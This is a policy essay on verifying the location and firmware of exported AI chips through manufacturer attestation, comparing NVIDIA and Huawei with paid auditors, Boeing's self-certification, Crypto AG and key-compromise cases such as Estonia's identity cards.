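Congress depended on the manufacturer in the same way when it considered what chips should attest to. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, cosponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of that interview, notes that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

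Foster wants the bill to pass and is the only source for what NVIDIA's representatives told him. But his account fits Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), which reported three months before the trade group's objection that NVIDIA had built location verification and demonstrated it privately. What the representatives reportedly told Foster may also be compatible with the objection, because the association speaks for many companies, some of which may have no such tool, and a rough estimate of a chip's country may not satisfy the bill's strictest option. Either way, lawmakers had to get their technical advice from an industry that would bear the cost of the rule.

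Reuters also reported that the feature would be an optional update for customers. A smuggler would not install it, but an honest customer might also decline, so a GPU that never reports is weak evidence of smuggling. NVIDIA later decided to require Fleet Intelligence from non-US neoclouds, which makes a missing report from those companies more informative, provided that NVIDIA acts on it.

### An experiment with paid auditors

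Economists have measured what happens when a checker depends on the party it checks. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the group the experiment covered hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year and sent its report to both the plant and the regulator.

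Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable. An audit often cost less than the measurements would have, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

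The researchers randomly placed half of 473 plants under new rules:

- A random draw matched each plant with an auditor, whom the plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

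Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

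Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

Some of the differences make the chipmaker easier to trust as a verifier. A firmware measurement either matches its reference value or doesn't, so a verifier can't adjust it to fall just below a limit. A Fleet Intelligence customer also can't choose a more lenient verifier than NVIDIA's. Location is easier to distort. If timing shows only that a GPU is within 300 kilometers of a server in Singapore, the GPU could also be in parts of Malaysia or Indonesia, and the manufacturer has to decide what to report.

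A chipmaker also has far more money at stake. A lenient auditor in Gujarat protected a fee of a few hundred dollars, while a chipmaker may be protecting an order worth hundreds of millions. The pressure to be lenient is weaker when chips are scarce, because a manufacturer that loses one customer can sell the same chips to another. It grows when chipmakers have to compete for buyers.

The surprise rechecks carry over best to chip attestation. Suppose a regulator rechecks each of a verifier's results with a probability of 20%. If the verifier issues ten false passes, the regulator has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of rechecking at least one. The recheck must rely on something the manufacturer doesn't control, such as fresh evidence from the GPU or a visit to the data center.

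### Certification by Boeing's own employees

The Gujarat auditors checked other companies' plants, but NVIDIA judges its own product when it decides which of its firmware releases are acceptable. This is closer to how the US certifies aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some of Boeing's employees to do certification work on its behalf. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

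The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed the aircraft's two crashes in less than five months on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee treated this as evidence against the regulations, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice.

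Several decisions the committee criticized resemble ones a chipmaker could make. One involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical. According to Good Morning America, the committee said this was a way to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. A chipmaker that leaves a location claim out of an attestation similarly keeps the chip's location from coming up for review.

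Boeing also withheld a simulator test result from the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee said withholding the result was inexcusable but conceded that no rule had required Boeing to share it, Business Jet Traveler reported. In 2016 an employee with FAA authority had raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the agency.

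The regulator was not a reliable check either. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, disputed that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

The comparison with Boeing has limits. Boeing's engineers misjudged a danger they had no wish to create, whereas a chipmaker might be judging a customer who is actively cheating. A chipmaker's errors would also be harder to detect, because a smuggled GPU keeps working and its owner has strong reason to hide it. A plane crash is public and leads investigators to examine the plane's certification, but a lenient chip verifier might never face such an inquiry. A regulator that relies on a chipmaker would therefore have to look for errors itself.

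### The case for letting the manufacturer check

The best argument for having the manufacturer check compliance is that it knows the chip. It wrote the firmware and is often the first to hear of a flaw, while an outsider might accept a dangerous firmware release or reject a sound one. This is a good reason to let the manufacturer supply endorsements and reference values, but a weaker reason to let it decide how long a GPU may go without attesting, which takes no knowledge of chip design. Knowing the design also doesn't tell the manufacturer where a chip went. By Huang's own account, other companies handle the machines between NVIDIA and the final user, and some of them may know more than NVIDIA about where a given GPU is.

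A manufacturer also faces penalties. NVIDIA warns investors in its annual report, which Warren's letter quotes, that violations could bring fines, criminal sanctions and limits on its business. In purely financial terms, a doubtful sale is still worth making if the profit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If the profit is $100 million and the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter the sale. Where the law requires knowledge, prosecutors have to discover the diversion and also prove what the company knew, which further lowers the chance of a penalty.

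Reputation seems to have had more visible effects. In November 2026, under pressure from Congress and the press, NVIDIA created a board committee on export controls, announced new compliance positions and made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. These are real changes, and they suggest the company cares about its reputation, but they came after prosecutors and journalists had made the smuggling public. Concern for reputation protects a regulator only if someone else can find out what the manufacturer missed or left out. It can also discourage strict checks, since some buyers may prefer a chipmaker known for asking few questions.

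### Remedies inside the company

A company can separate the people who judge customers from the people who sell to them. On November 17, 2026, NVIDIA announced that its trade compliance and national security teams would report directly to the new board committee, and to the interim chief executive on daily operations. The committee has three directors, meets at least quarterly and retains outside experts. On November 30, with Huang back as chief executive, the company said a new chief compliance officer would report to Huang and the board.

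AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026) quoted two outside observers on this change. Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, considered it normal for a compliance officer to report to both, but said the critical question is who can hire, fire and set the pay of that officer. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, called the role "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive" and suspected that it might even give Huang more freedom by creating an appearance of monitoring. Both were judging only the reporting structure, since NVIDIA was still considering candidates.

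A more specific test would be whether the compliance officer could tell BIS that a large customer's GPUs aren't sending attestations without asking Huang first. Neither announcement covers this or who decides on revocation. Boeing's experience suggests that formal authority may not be enough, since its certification staff had authority from the FAA but still worked for Boeing.

An outside audit of the verification service could uncover more. The auditor would need to know when the company learned of each flaw, when it stopped accepting the affected firmware, why it made each revocation, and how many of each customer's GPUs are not reporting. The auditor could also appraise a random sample of saved GPU reports again. Warren's letter asked whether NVIDIA's audit committee had ever used external auditors to evaluate its export compliance.

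The Gujarat results suggest that if the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor will have a reason to please the manufacturer, and so will have a conflict of interest too. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, pay from a fund to which all chipmakers contribute, and have someone else recheck a sample of the work. Even then, an auditor who came once a year would find many problems months late and could examine only what the company had kept. Moving the appraisal out of the company would avoid some of these limits.

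Lawmakers could also make the manufacturer liable for false results. If liability didn't depend on knowledge, the company would gain nothing by staying ignorant. But it might become too strict. If Calder had to pay for every false pass but not for a false fail, it would fail any GPU it had the slightest doubt about, and the operator would bear the cost. The rule would also have to make Calder compensate operators for wrongful failures.

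Liability for false statements also gives a company a reason to make fewer statements. Calder could drop its location claim, or mark every GPU that stops responding as "unknown". To prevent this, the law would have to list the claims that each result must contain and set a deadline for reporting unresponsive GPUs.

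## Pressure from the manufacturer's home government

Auditors and liability rules can make a chipmaker answer for its own choices, but the company must also obey its home government. That government may want something quite different from what a foreign regulator wants. Suppose Calder's home government decides to use the company against the regulator abroad that licenses training runs. It could demand four things:

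1. Certificates for devices that are not genuine.
2. Revocation of certificates, or refusal of service, for one country.
3. Disclosure of data that Calder collects during attestation.
4. Signed firmware that reports falsely.

Governments have openly cut off chip supplies and demanded companies' records. No government is publicly known to have ordered an AI chipmaker to certify a fake device or sign deceptive firmware, so those demands remain speculative, though they have close precedents elsewhere.

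| Demand | Possible power in the US | Possible power in China | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificates | All Writs Act or intelligence orders, both untested for this | National Intelligence Law | Duplicate identifiers, or more certified chips than the factory made |
| Revocation or refusal | Export controls, sanctions | Export Control Law | Failures across one country on the same day |
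| Disclosure | Export-control subpoenas, surveillance orders | Data Security Law, National Intelligence Law | Usually nothing |
| False firmware | All Writs Act or intelligence orders, both untested for this | National Intelligence Law | Reports that disagree with power use, or an unexplained reference value |

### Disclosure and refusal of service

Of the demands a home government could make of the manufacturer, disclosure of data has the clearest legal basis. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS demand records from exporters, by subpoena if necessary. Fleet Intelligence gives NVIDIA a year of data on which GPUs a foreign operator runs, how heavily they are used and roughly where they are. BIS could ask NVIDIA for all of it, and the operator might never find out. US surveillance law also allows secret orders to communications providers, but it is unclear whether a company that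 runs an attestation service counts as one. China's Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police and state security bodies collect data.

A company may also share data without an order. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that a new team, led by a vice president for global intelligence, will "engage stakeholders in the Intelligence and National Security community". That doesn't show that the team will hand over attestation data. A foreign regulator could ask NVIDIA to promise in writing not to share this data, but a promise would not override a lawful order.

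Refusal of service has precedents too. In April 2025 US officials told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed for that market. The public learned of the letter within a week because NVIDIA expected to lose up to $5.5 billion and had to tell investors. In May BIS sent similar letters to makers of chip-design software, then withdrew them in early July during trade talks.

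These powers probably reach some parts of attestation more easily than others. Export rules cover firmware because it is software. A signed answer that a certificate is "revoked" is harder to classify, although US sanctions law can also forbid services. Operators would notice if every GPU in one country failed attestation on the same morning, but they would find it harder to recognize slower pressure, for example a three-month delay in supplying reference values for new firmware.

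If the local regulator allows only chips that pass attestation to run, a revocation ordered in Washington or Beijing would legally require operators to shut down the affected chips, even though a failed attestation doesn't itself stop a GPU. The regulator can limit this risk by including in its own policy a grace period for chips that recently passed.

### Orders to sign something false

False certificates would let Calder's home government hide its own computing. The government could give ordinary computers the identities of GPUs, let them answer a treaty body's checks from a declared site, and run the real GPUs elsewhere. It could also steal a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Some operators release weights only to a GPU that passes attestation, so a computer posing as a GPU could receive them if it had such a certificate and a place on the operator's network.

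Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm described the same danger for websites in *Certified Lies* (2011). Web browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and at the time any authority could certify any site. Soghoian and Stamm argued that a government could compel an authority in its jurisdiction to certify a false copy of a website, then use the copy to intercept supposedly secure traffic. They had no direct evidence that a government had done this, but they found a company marketing interception equipment suited to it.

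Their defense was a browser add-on that recorded which country's authority had certified each site and warned the user if the country changed. This would not work for GPUs because NVIDIA's verifier accepts only NVIDIA's certificates, so a certificate that a government forced NVIDIA to issue would show the same company and country as any other.

If someone other than Calder ran the verifier, Calder would have to publish a reference value for the deceptive firmware, or the verifier would reject it. The regulator could then ask why an unannounced release existed. Calder could avoid that question by shipping the firmware to every customer, but outside researchers would then have thousands of copies to study. When Calder runs the verifier itself, it can pass the deceptive firmware without publishing anything.

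The closest US precedent for forcing a manufacturer to write firmware came in February 2016, when a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case in March after getting into the phone another way. Another magistrate judge, in New York, had refused to order Apple to help unlock a different phone. No appeals court settled whether the Act allows such orders.

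An order to deceive a foreign regulator would require a much broader reading of the act. The FBI had a warrant for one phone in its possession, whereas Calder's government would want false reports from machines abroad, perhaps for years. That government would more likely use a secret intelligence order or ask for voluntary help, and outsiders can't rule out either.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader as written. It requires organizations to support and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. Lawyers disagree about whether it could require a company to sabotage its own products, but a Chinese company that argued it could not would be unlikely to win in court.

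### What Washington already requires

The US government's known demands on chipmakers are mostly public and concern who gets the chips. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule under which a Chinese company's remote use of chips in another country can require a US license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that, under the rule's main test, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center providing more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, or in Macau. The unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers that already provide this much computing to such customers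 have 90 days to get a license.

Morrison Foerster points out that the limit also applies to changes of use after export. A Malaysian operator could buy 2,000 GPUs for local customers and break the rule a year later by renting half of them to a firm in Shenzhen. None of NVIDIA's current attestation claims would reveal this, so the rule gives the US government a reason to want chips to report more.

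The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in those countries if exporters file certain reports. Governments that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules. A Malaysian regulator that relied on NVIDIA's records would therefore depend on a company whose government may use the same records to judge whether Malaysia tolerates evasion.

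The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shared these decisions with other government bodies. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A foreign regulator that reached an understanding with BIS about attestation data might find that other government bodies had different plans.

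NVIDIA said it was implementing the rule worldwide. It also supports legislation to give the rule "statutory authorization", which suggests the rule's current legal basis may be open to challenge. A company under investigation has good reason not to bring that challenge, so a foreign regulator can't assume that NVIDIA would fight a legally doubtful order.

The conditions on H200 sales to China give the US government money and access to the chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The next month BIS set the license conditions, which included testing by an independent laboratory in the US and a cap on Chinese shipments at half the volume sold to US customers. The government imposed the 25% as a tariff on chips arriving in the US from Taiwan, which avoids the constitutional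 ban on taxing exports.

The fee gives the government a financial interest in sales that it also polices. The test, meant to confirm the chip's performance, brings each shipment to the US between the factory and the customer. There is no public evidence that anyone has tampered with an H200 there. But NVIDIA's device certificate covers the key in the chip, so a buyer could not use it to rule out a later change to the circuit board around the chip.

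In August 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel. It paid $8.9 billion, mostly with grants it had already promised the company. The stake is passive, so the government has no board seat and must vote with Intel's board, with some exceptions. The government could already serve Intel with an order without owning shares, so the stake adds little to its power to compel the company. But a foreign regulator that uses Intel's verifier is now relying on a company partly owned by another state.

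Informal influence may matter more than any of these arrangements. Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November 2026 during a scandal that raised national security concerns. Less than two weeks later the board reinstated him, citing input from senior US officials. Semafor reported that Trump had telephoned a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, according to Mollman in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. When the board agreed, Trump wrote that NVIDIA should fulfill its "Patriotic Duty to protect U.S. National Security" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). These events did not involve attestation, but a president who can help decide who runs the company may not need a court order to get its cooperation.

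### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, which NVIDIA's representatives reportedly told Foster they could implement, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose this rule. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, using techniques already feasible at enactment.

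The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the department. Newsroom America lists the options as inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and pings that reveal a chip's location. "Attestation" here means a company's own assurance, which need not include anything signed by a chip.

The choice between inspections and pings matters a great deal to other countries because pings would require exported GPUs to respond to someone, presumably the manufacturer, under a US legal mandate, while inspections would leave the chips unchanged. The limit to feasible techniques favors existing tools, so the department might make NVIDIA's contract condition about Fleet Intelligence a legal requirement.

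Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. An operator who knew the date could borrow GPUs to fill the gaps in its racks. The objection is fair, but the department could require surprise visits in its own rules.

As of December 5, 2026, the bill is not law. Senators are considering it and two other chip-security bills for inclusion in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026,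 quoting Politico). His support makes inclusion more likely, but negotiators have not published a final text.

### China's questions to NVIDIA

The proposal weakened trust in NVIDIA in China before Congress had voted on it. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by US experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told NVIDIA to explain the risks and provide supporting documents.

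NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer argued in a blog post that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. The Chinese regulator has published no evidence of a backdoor. It also had reasons besides security to discourage purchases, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips.

NVIDIA's denial may be accurate and still leave a Chinese buyer uneasy, because it applied only to chips the company had already built. NVIDIA could not promise what Congress would require later, and it signs the firmware updates that might implement a new requirement.

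China has objected loudly to US chip policy since then. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on November 17 that China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures if the US enforced the remote-access rule. Five days earlier, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the US of "overstretching" national security when a reporter asked about a Chinese university's reported purchase of H200s (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). Both statements came before NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for non-US neoclouds on November 30. China does not seem to have responded publicly to that requirement.

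NVIDIA hasn't clarified whether the requirement covers neoclouds in China. If it does, a Chinese company with licensed H200s would have to send inventory and usage data to the US. China would face the full risk of disclosure, even though Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips such as the H200 without attestation, so the US would get data that the operator could have altered.

### Huawei as endorser

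A foreign regulator has to ask the same questions about Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators are China's main alternative to NVIDIA's. If Huawei certified the keys in Ascend chips and ran the verifier for a regulator in the Gulf, China's government could ask it for false certificates or firmware under the National Intelligence Law. Huawei has long said it would refuse such a request, and has cited a Chinese law firm's opinion that the law doesn't oblige it to install backdoors. Outside lawyers have disputed that reading, and a foreign regulator can't test whether Huawei would refuse.

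Two other Chinese laws could affect Huawei's attestations even if Huawei acts honestly. The Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If Huawei kept its attestation logs in Shenzhen, the Gulf regulator might need Beijing's permission to see records about chips in its own country. The regulator could avoid this by requiring Huawei to store the logs locally.

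Chinese rules from 2021 also require companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, and restrict sharing undisclosed flaws with organizations abroad. If Huawei found a flaw that let operators falsify evidence, the Chinese government would know within two days, while the Gulf regulator might keep accepting the faulty firmware for weeks. US law places no equivalent general duty on NVIDIA, though NVIDIA could choose to tell US officials first.

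China has shown that it will interrupt chip supplies in a dispute. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China barred the company from exporting products from its Chinese plants. It later granted exemptions. Ordering Huawei to stop serving one country's regulator would go further but use a similar kind of power.

A regulator that replaces NVIDIA chips with Huawei's Ascend chips becomes exposed to pressure from China and may still face pressure from the US. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with US technology and without the necessary license.

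Britain tried to manage this kind of dependence by inspecting Huawei's telecom equipment. Huawei funded a center, opened in 2010, where security-cleared British staff examined the company's source code. In 2019 the center's oversight board reported that it still could not be confident that the inspected code was the code running in British networks. A reference value is supposed to provide that link, and the inspectors could not establish it even with Huawei's cooperation and years of access. British officials blamed the flaws they found on poor engineering, not on the Chinese state.

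### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, deceived its foreign customers for decades on behalf of governments. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. They had the machines designed so that their codebreakers could read the messages. The BND left the operation in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the operation in 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

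Customers had the machines in their own buildings and could study them freely, and some grew suspicious. Iran arrested one of Crypto's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he didn't know about the operation, and neither did most of the company's employees. A regulator might therefore learn little from interviewing a chipmaker's engineers, because they could be honest but mistaken.

US intelligence also used the operation to read the Egyptian delegation's messages to Cairo during the 1978 Camp David talks, which the US was mediating between Egypt and Israel. Egypt had trusted a neutral country's product in negotiations where the US was an interested party.

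The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had Western ties, so they never bought the machines. This protected them, though they couldn't have known from suspicion alone exactly what was wrong.

Crypto AG is an imperfect analogy for NVIDIA or Huawei. Its owners controlled it directly and wanted to read messages, whereas a government pressuring a chipmaker would mostly want to change what a regulator believes. NVIDIA is also a listed company whose products thousands of outside researchers examine, which makes it harder to keep a secret for long, especially a weakness built into every chip. A few false certificates would be much easier to hide, because only the people who issued them would need to know.

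### Domestic rules and treaties

A state can reasonably trust a foreign manufacturer's certificates for its own rules but reject the same certificates for a treaty, because it suspects different parties of cheating in each case.

A Malaysian regulator that licenses large training runs might suspect a local operator of exceeding its limit. The US government has no obvious reason to help that operator and may well want to catch it too, so NVIDIA's certificate is useful evidence from a company the suspect doesn't control. If the regulator doubts a result, it can send inspectors to the site under Malaysian law. It still has to worry about disclosure and refusal of service, but the certificates are probably sound.

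Suppose that China and the US agree to limit training runs, and NVIDIA certifies the chips in American data centers. China would mainly suspect the US government of cheating, and that government has legal power over NVIDIA. Accepting NVIDIA's certificates would therefore come close to accepting the US government's word that it was complying. A government that obtained false certificates from NVIDIA could invent any number of GPUs, whereas an operator who extracts the key from one GPU can falsify only that GPU's reports. Chinese inspectors could not check American data centers in person unless the treaty gave them that right.

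The US could place some trust in NVIDIA's certificates for chips in China, because the Chinese government doesn't control NVIDIA. China would fear that NVIDIA, under orders from the US government, would falsely report that a compliant Chinese data center had failed. With Huawei's chips, the two governments' positions would be reversed.

A treaty could have each side's experts appraise the evidence separately, but both would still start from a certificate that one side's company had signed. They would need a way to check the chips without relying on that signature. Malaysia and Indonesia, by contrast, might accept NVIDIA's certificates for a treaty between themselves if neither thought Washington favored the other.

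## What fails when one manufacturer's keys or services fail

Even if Calder is honest and no government pressures it, a thief may copy one of its signing keys, or its servers may go down. Failures higher in the certificate chain usually affect more GPUs. Design flaws are an exception, because a single one can expose the individual keys of millions of chips.

### From one chip's key up to the root

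Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found five certificates in the chain on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA's root certifies a key for the GPU model, the model key certifies a "provisioner" key, and the provisioner key certifies the device key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacturing. As in DICE, the chip uses the device key to certify an attestation key that changes with the chip's firmware, and signs its reports with the attestation key. The certificates between the root and the chip are called intermediate certificates.

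The table assumes that a thief copies a key and the manufacturer has to withdraw it, or that a service stops.

| Key or service | What stops working | What an attacker could falsely assert | GPUs affected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device key | That GPU's attestation | That the GPU runs any chosen firmware | One, unless a design flaw exposes many | Usually new hardware |
| Intermediate key | Attestation for every GPU certified under it | That invented GPUs exist and run approved firmware | A product line, or one factory's output | New certificates |
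| Root key | Attestation for every GPU under that root | The same, for any model | Potentially all | A new root in every verifier, and new certificates below it |
| Key that signs reference values | Firmware checks that rely on it | That altered firmware is approved | All that run the releases concerned | New signatures, or newer drivers and firmware |
| Key that signs results | Trust in the verifier's results | A "pass" for any GPU, real or invented | All that the verifier checks | A new key and repeated checks, with no change to the chips |
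| Online services | New checks | That a revoked certificate is still good, if the attacker controls the status service | All whose verifiers use the service | Repairs, or a move to another service |

A stolen key does far more damage than a lost one. If a fire destroyed Calder's only copy of a provisioner key, Calder could not certify new GPUs with it, but GPUs it had already certified would still pass verification. A thief who copied the key could certify any number of invented GPUs, as a dishonest Calder could, and sign measurements for them that matched the reference values.

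When a chip's key leaks, recovery depends on which key it was. A firmware update gives an H100 a new attestation key, but no update can change the device key in its fuses. AMD's server processors derive a separate signing key for each firmware version, so an attacker who learns one version's key can't compute the next version's. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, describes how researchers extracted the underlying secret from AMD's Milan generation using software alone. Anyone with that secret can forge reports for every firmware version, including one released to fix the problem.

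An intermediate key should be easier to replace, because the keys in the chips would still be secret. Calder could sign new certificates for the same device keys, using its factory records to tell real chips from invented ones. If only the model key had leaked, a driver update might be enough. The H100's driver supplies the model and provisioner certificates, so a new driver could carry a provisioner certificate signed with a new model key.

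NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users whose GPU has an expired or invalid certificate to find a replacement. In its list of error messages, NVIDIA also recommends replacing the device or software if the company has revoked any certificate in the GPU's chain.

A manufacturer can limit the damage by putting fewer chips under each intermediate certificate. AMD has one per processor family. For the switch trays that connect GPUs in a rack, NVIDIA uses separate intermediate certificates for each manufacturing facility, so a key stolen at one factory need not affect trays from another (NVIDIA, 2026).

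A stolen root key is the worst case because there is no higher key to revoke it. Everyone who runs a verifier has to remove the old root and install a new one. NVIDIA's verifier uses its own stored copy of the root so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one, but this means that replacing the root requires changing every copy of the verifier.

An owner that had already certified its chips under its own root could keep using them. The owner relies on the manufacturer's certificate only once, when issuing its own, so a later theft of the manufacturer's key would not affect those chips. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes data-center hardware standards, has drafted a specification for this kind of certification. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network adapters have room for customers' certificates, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*,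 but the separate security chips it calls external roots of trust accept only NVIDIA's.

NVIDIA signs its reference values under a separate certificate chain, so a thief with that key could approve altered firmware but could not forge GPU identities. To run the altered firmware, the thief would also need to bypass secure boot, since the GPU rejects firmware without a valid NVIDIA signature. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate behind a set of reference values, unaltered GPUs running that release would fail attestation until their owners switched to another release.

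A manufacturer can also forget to replace a certificate before it expires. The certificate used to verify Intel's signed data on current firmware versions was due to expire on May 21, 2025. Jun Kimura, of the software company Datachain, asked on Intel's forum whether a new one was coming, because Datachain's system strictly checked expiry dates. Intel issued a replacement in time.

The key that signs results is the easiest to replace. The harm a thief could do with it depends on how results reach the regulator. In the passport pattern, an operator could present a forged result directly, but in the background-check pattern, a forger would also have to interfere with the verifier's connection to the regulator. After a theft, a regulator that had kept the GPUs' original reports could appraise them again.

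### The flaw in Estonia's identity cards

In 2017 a flaw at the bottom of the chain affected far more devices than most thefts of an intermediate key could. Chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated keys by a faulty method that let an attacker calculate a private key from the matching public key. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) estimated that a billion or more chips were affected worldwide. They included the chips in 800,000 Estonian identity cards and the security chips in computers from at least four manufacturers. The certificates on these devices were correctly signed, so checking the chain would not have revealed the flaw.

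Estonia learned of the problem from an international group of researchers, because the vendors and official channels had failed to notify it. In early November the government suspended the certificates on 760,000 cards. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said officials knew of no identity theft but believed the threat had become real, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*. Nearly 5,000 public and private services relied on the cards, and most could no longer go back to paper and face-to-face checks.

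Estonia recovered without replacing every card. The chips contained more than one cryptographic library, so engineers could switch to a different kind of key that the flaw did not affect. Until March 31, 2018, cardholders could install the fix from any computer with an internet connection and a card reader. Estonia had already used remote updates earlier in 2017 to replace certificates that relied on an outdated hash function. Devising the solution was fairly quick, according to Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company. Most of the time went into building and testing the new card software and adapting the update system and the services that accepted the cards.

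If the H100's device keys had a similar flaw, NVIDIA could not copy this recovery, because it sets those keys permanently in the silicon. A design that let the chip generate a second identity key in the field would help, but someone would have to certify the new key. Using the old key to certify it would be unsafe, since an attacker might have the old key. Calder might have to recall the chips or send staff to the data centers to certify the new keys.

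### Keys extracted from server processors

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD processors. They used an extracted key to forge a report containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's checks at the highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

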